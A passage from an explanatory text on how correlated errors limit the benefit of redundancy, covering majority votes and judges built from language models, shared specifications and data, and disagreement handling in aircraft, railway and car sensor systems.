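Here N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Eight answers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more answers can't raise this above 1/ρ ≈ 3.3. The paper tried to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, but this didn't help. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

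*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates what happens to a majority vote with an unlimited number of models. In its mathematical model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every model. If each is right with probability α, the vote's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. The table shows the result for models that are each right 80% of the time.

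| Correlation ρ | Error rate of an unlimited vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

The vote still fails when a question is so hard that most models get it wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. The paper attributes this to shared errors, though the vote also gave the weakest models as much weight as the best one.

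Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and finds 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted half as many. No method that chooses among the models' answers can solve these 17 problems. The number is small, however, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure of all 67 models.

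Models that act as judges face the same limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if all the judges' errors are equally and positively correlated, adding judges increases the independent evidence only up to a limit. Choosing less similar models can help. By the formula above, two judges with an error correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.4 independent ones, and two with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 1.8. But the less similar judge may also be less accurate, so a shop would have to test the combination on its own photos.

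### Wrong specifications, shared data and disagreements

If the specification is wrong, every version that follows it is wrong too. The shop's formula allows three refunds of 200 dollars for one order, so if three teams implement it correctly, all three programs will allow them. Similarly, independent proof checkers can all accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

Checks that share data fail in similar ways. Three policy checks that read the same forged "damaged" entry will all approve the refund, and three satellite receivers on one aircraft can all compute the same spoofed position. Each additional check therefore needs its own source of information.

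Designers must also decide what happens when units disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each compare the outputs of two different programs. On the Airbus A310, the programs control the slats and flaps. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a preset delay, and backup procedures allow the crew to continue and land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red.

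Such pairs work because a safe action is available when the two units disagree. The table compares them with other arrangements, assuming that each unit fails 1,000 times per million decisions and that units share 10% of their failures.

| Arrangement | Undetected wrong decisions per million | Stops per million |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two units, stop if they disagree | About 100 | About 1,800 |
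| Three units, follow the majority | About 100 | Almost none |

The third unit hardly reduces the number of wrong decisions, but it prevents nearly all the stops. That makes it worth having on an aircraft, which must keep flying, but often unnecessary on a railway.

Working units can also give different results. Suppose two distance sensors are each accurate to within 1 m but take their measurements 0.05 s apart. At 20 m/s, the car moves 1 m between measurements, so the readings can differ by 3 m although neither sensor is faulty. Allowing a difference of only 2 m would cause false alarms, but allowing 3 m would let larger errors through. Knight and Leveson had to give all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers because, in an earlier experiment, correct programs had appeared to fail when they rounded differently.

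Comparing units also takes time. If a network independently loses 10% of readings, all three arrive only 73% of the time, and a car that waits for the missing readings brakes on older data. At least two arrive 97% of the time. The car could act on the shorter of those two distances, as in the earlier example with a radar and a camera, instead of waiting for the third.
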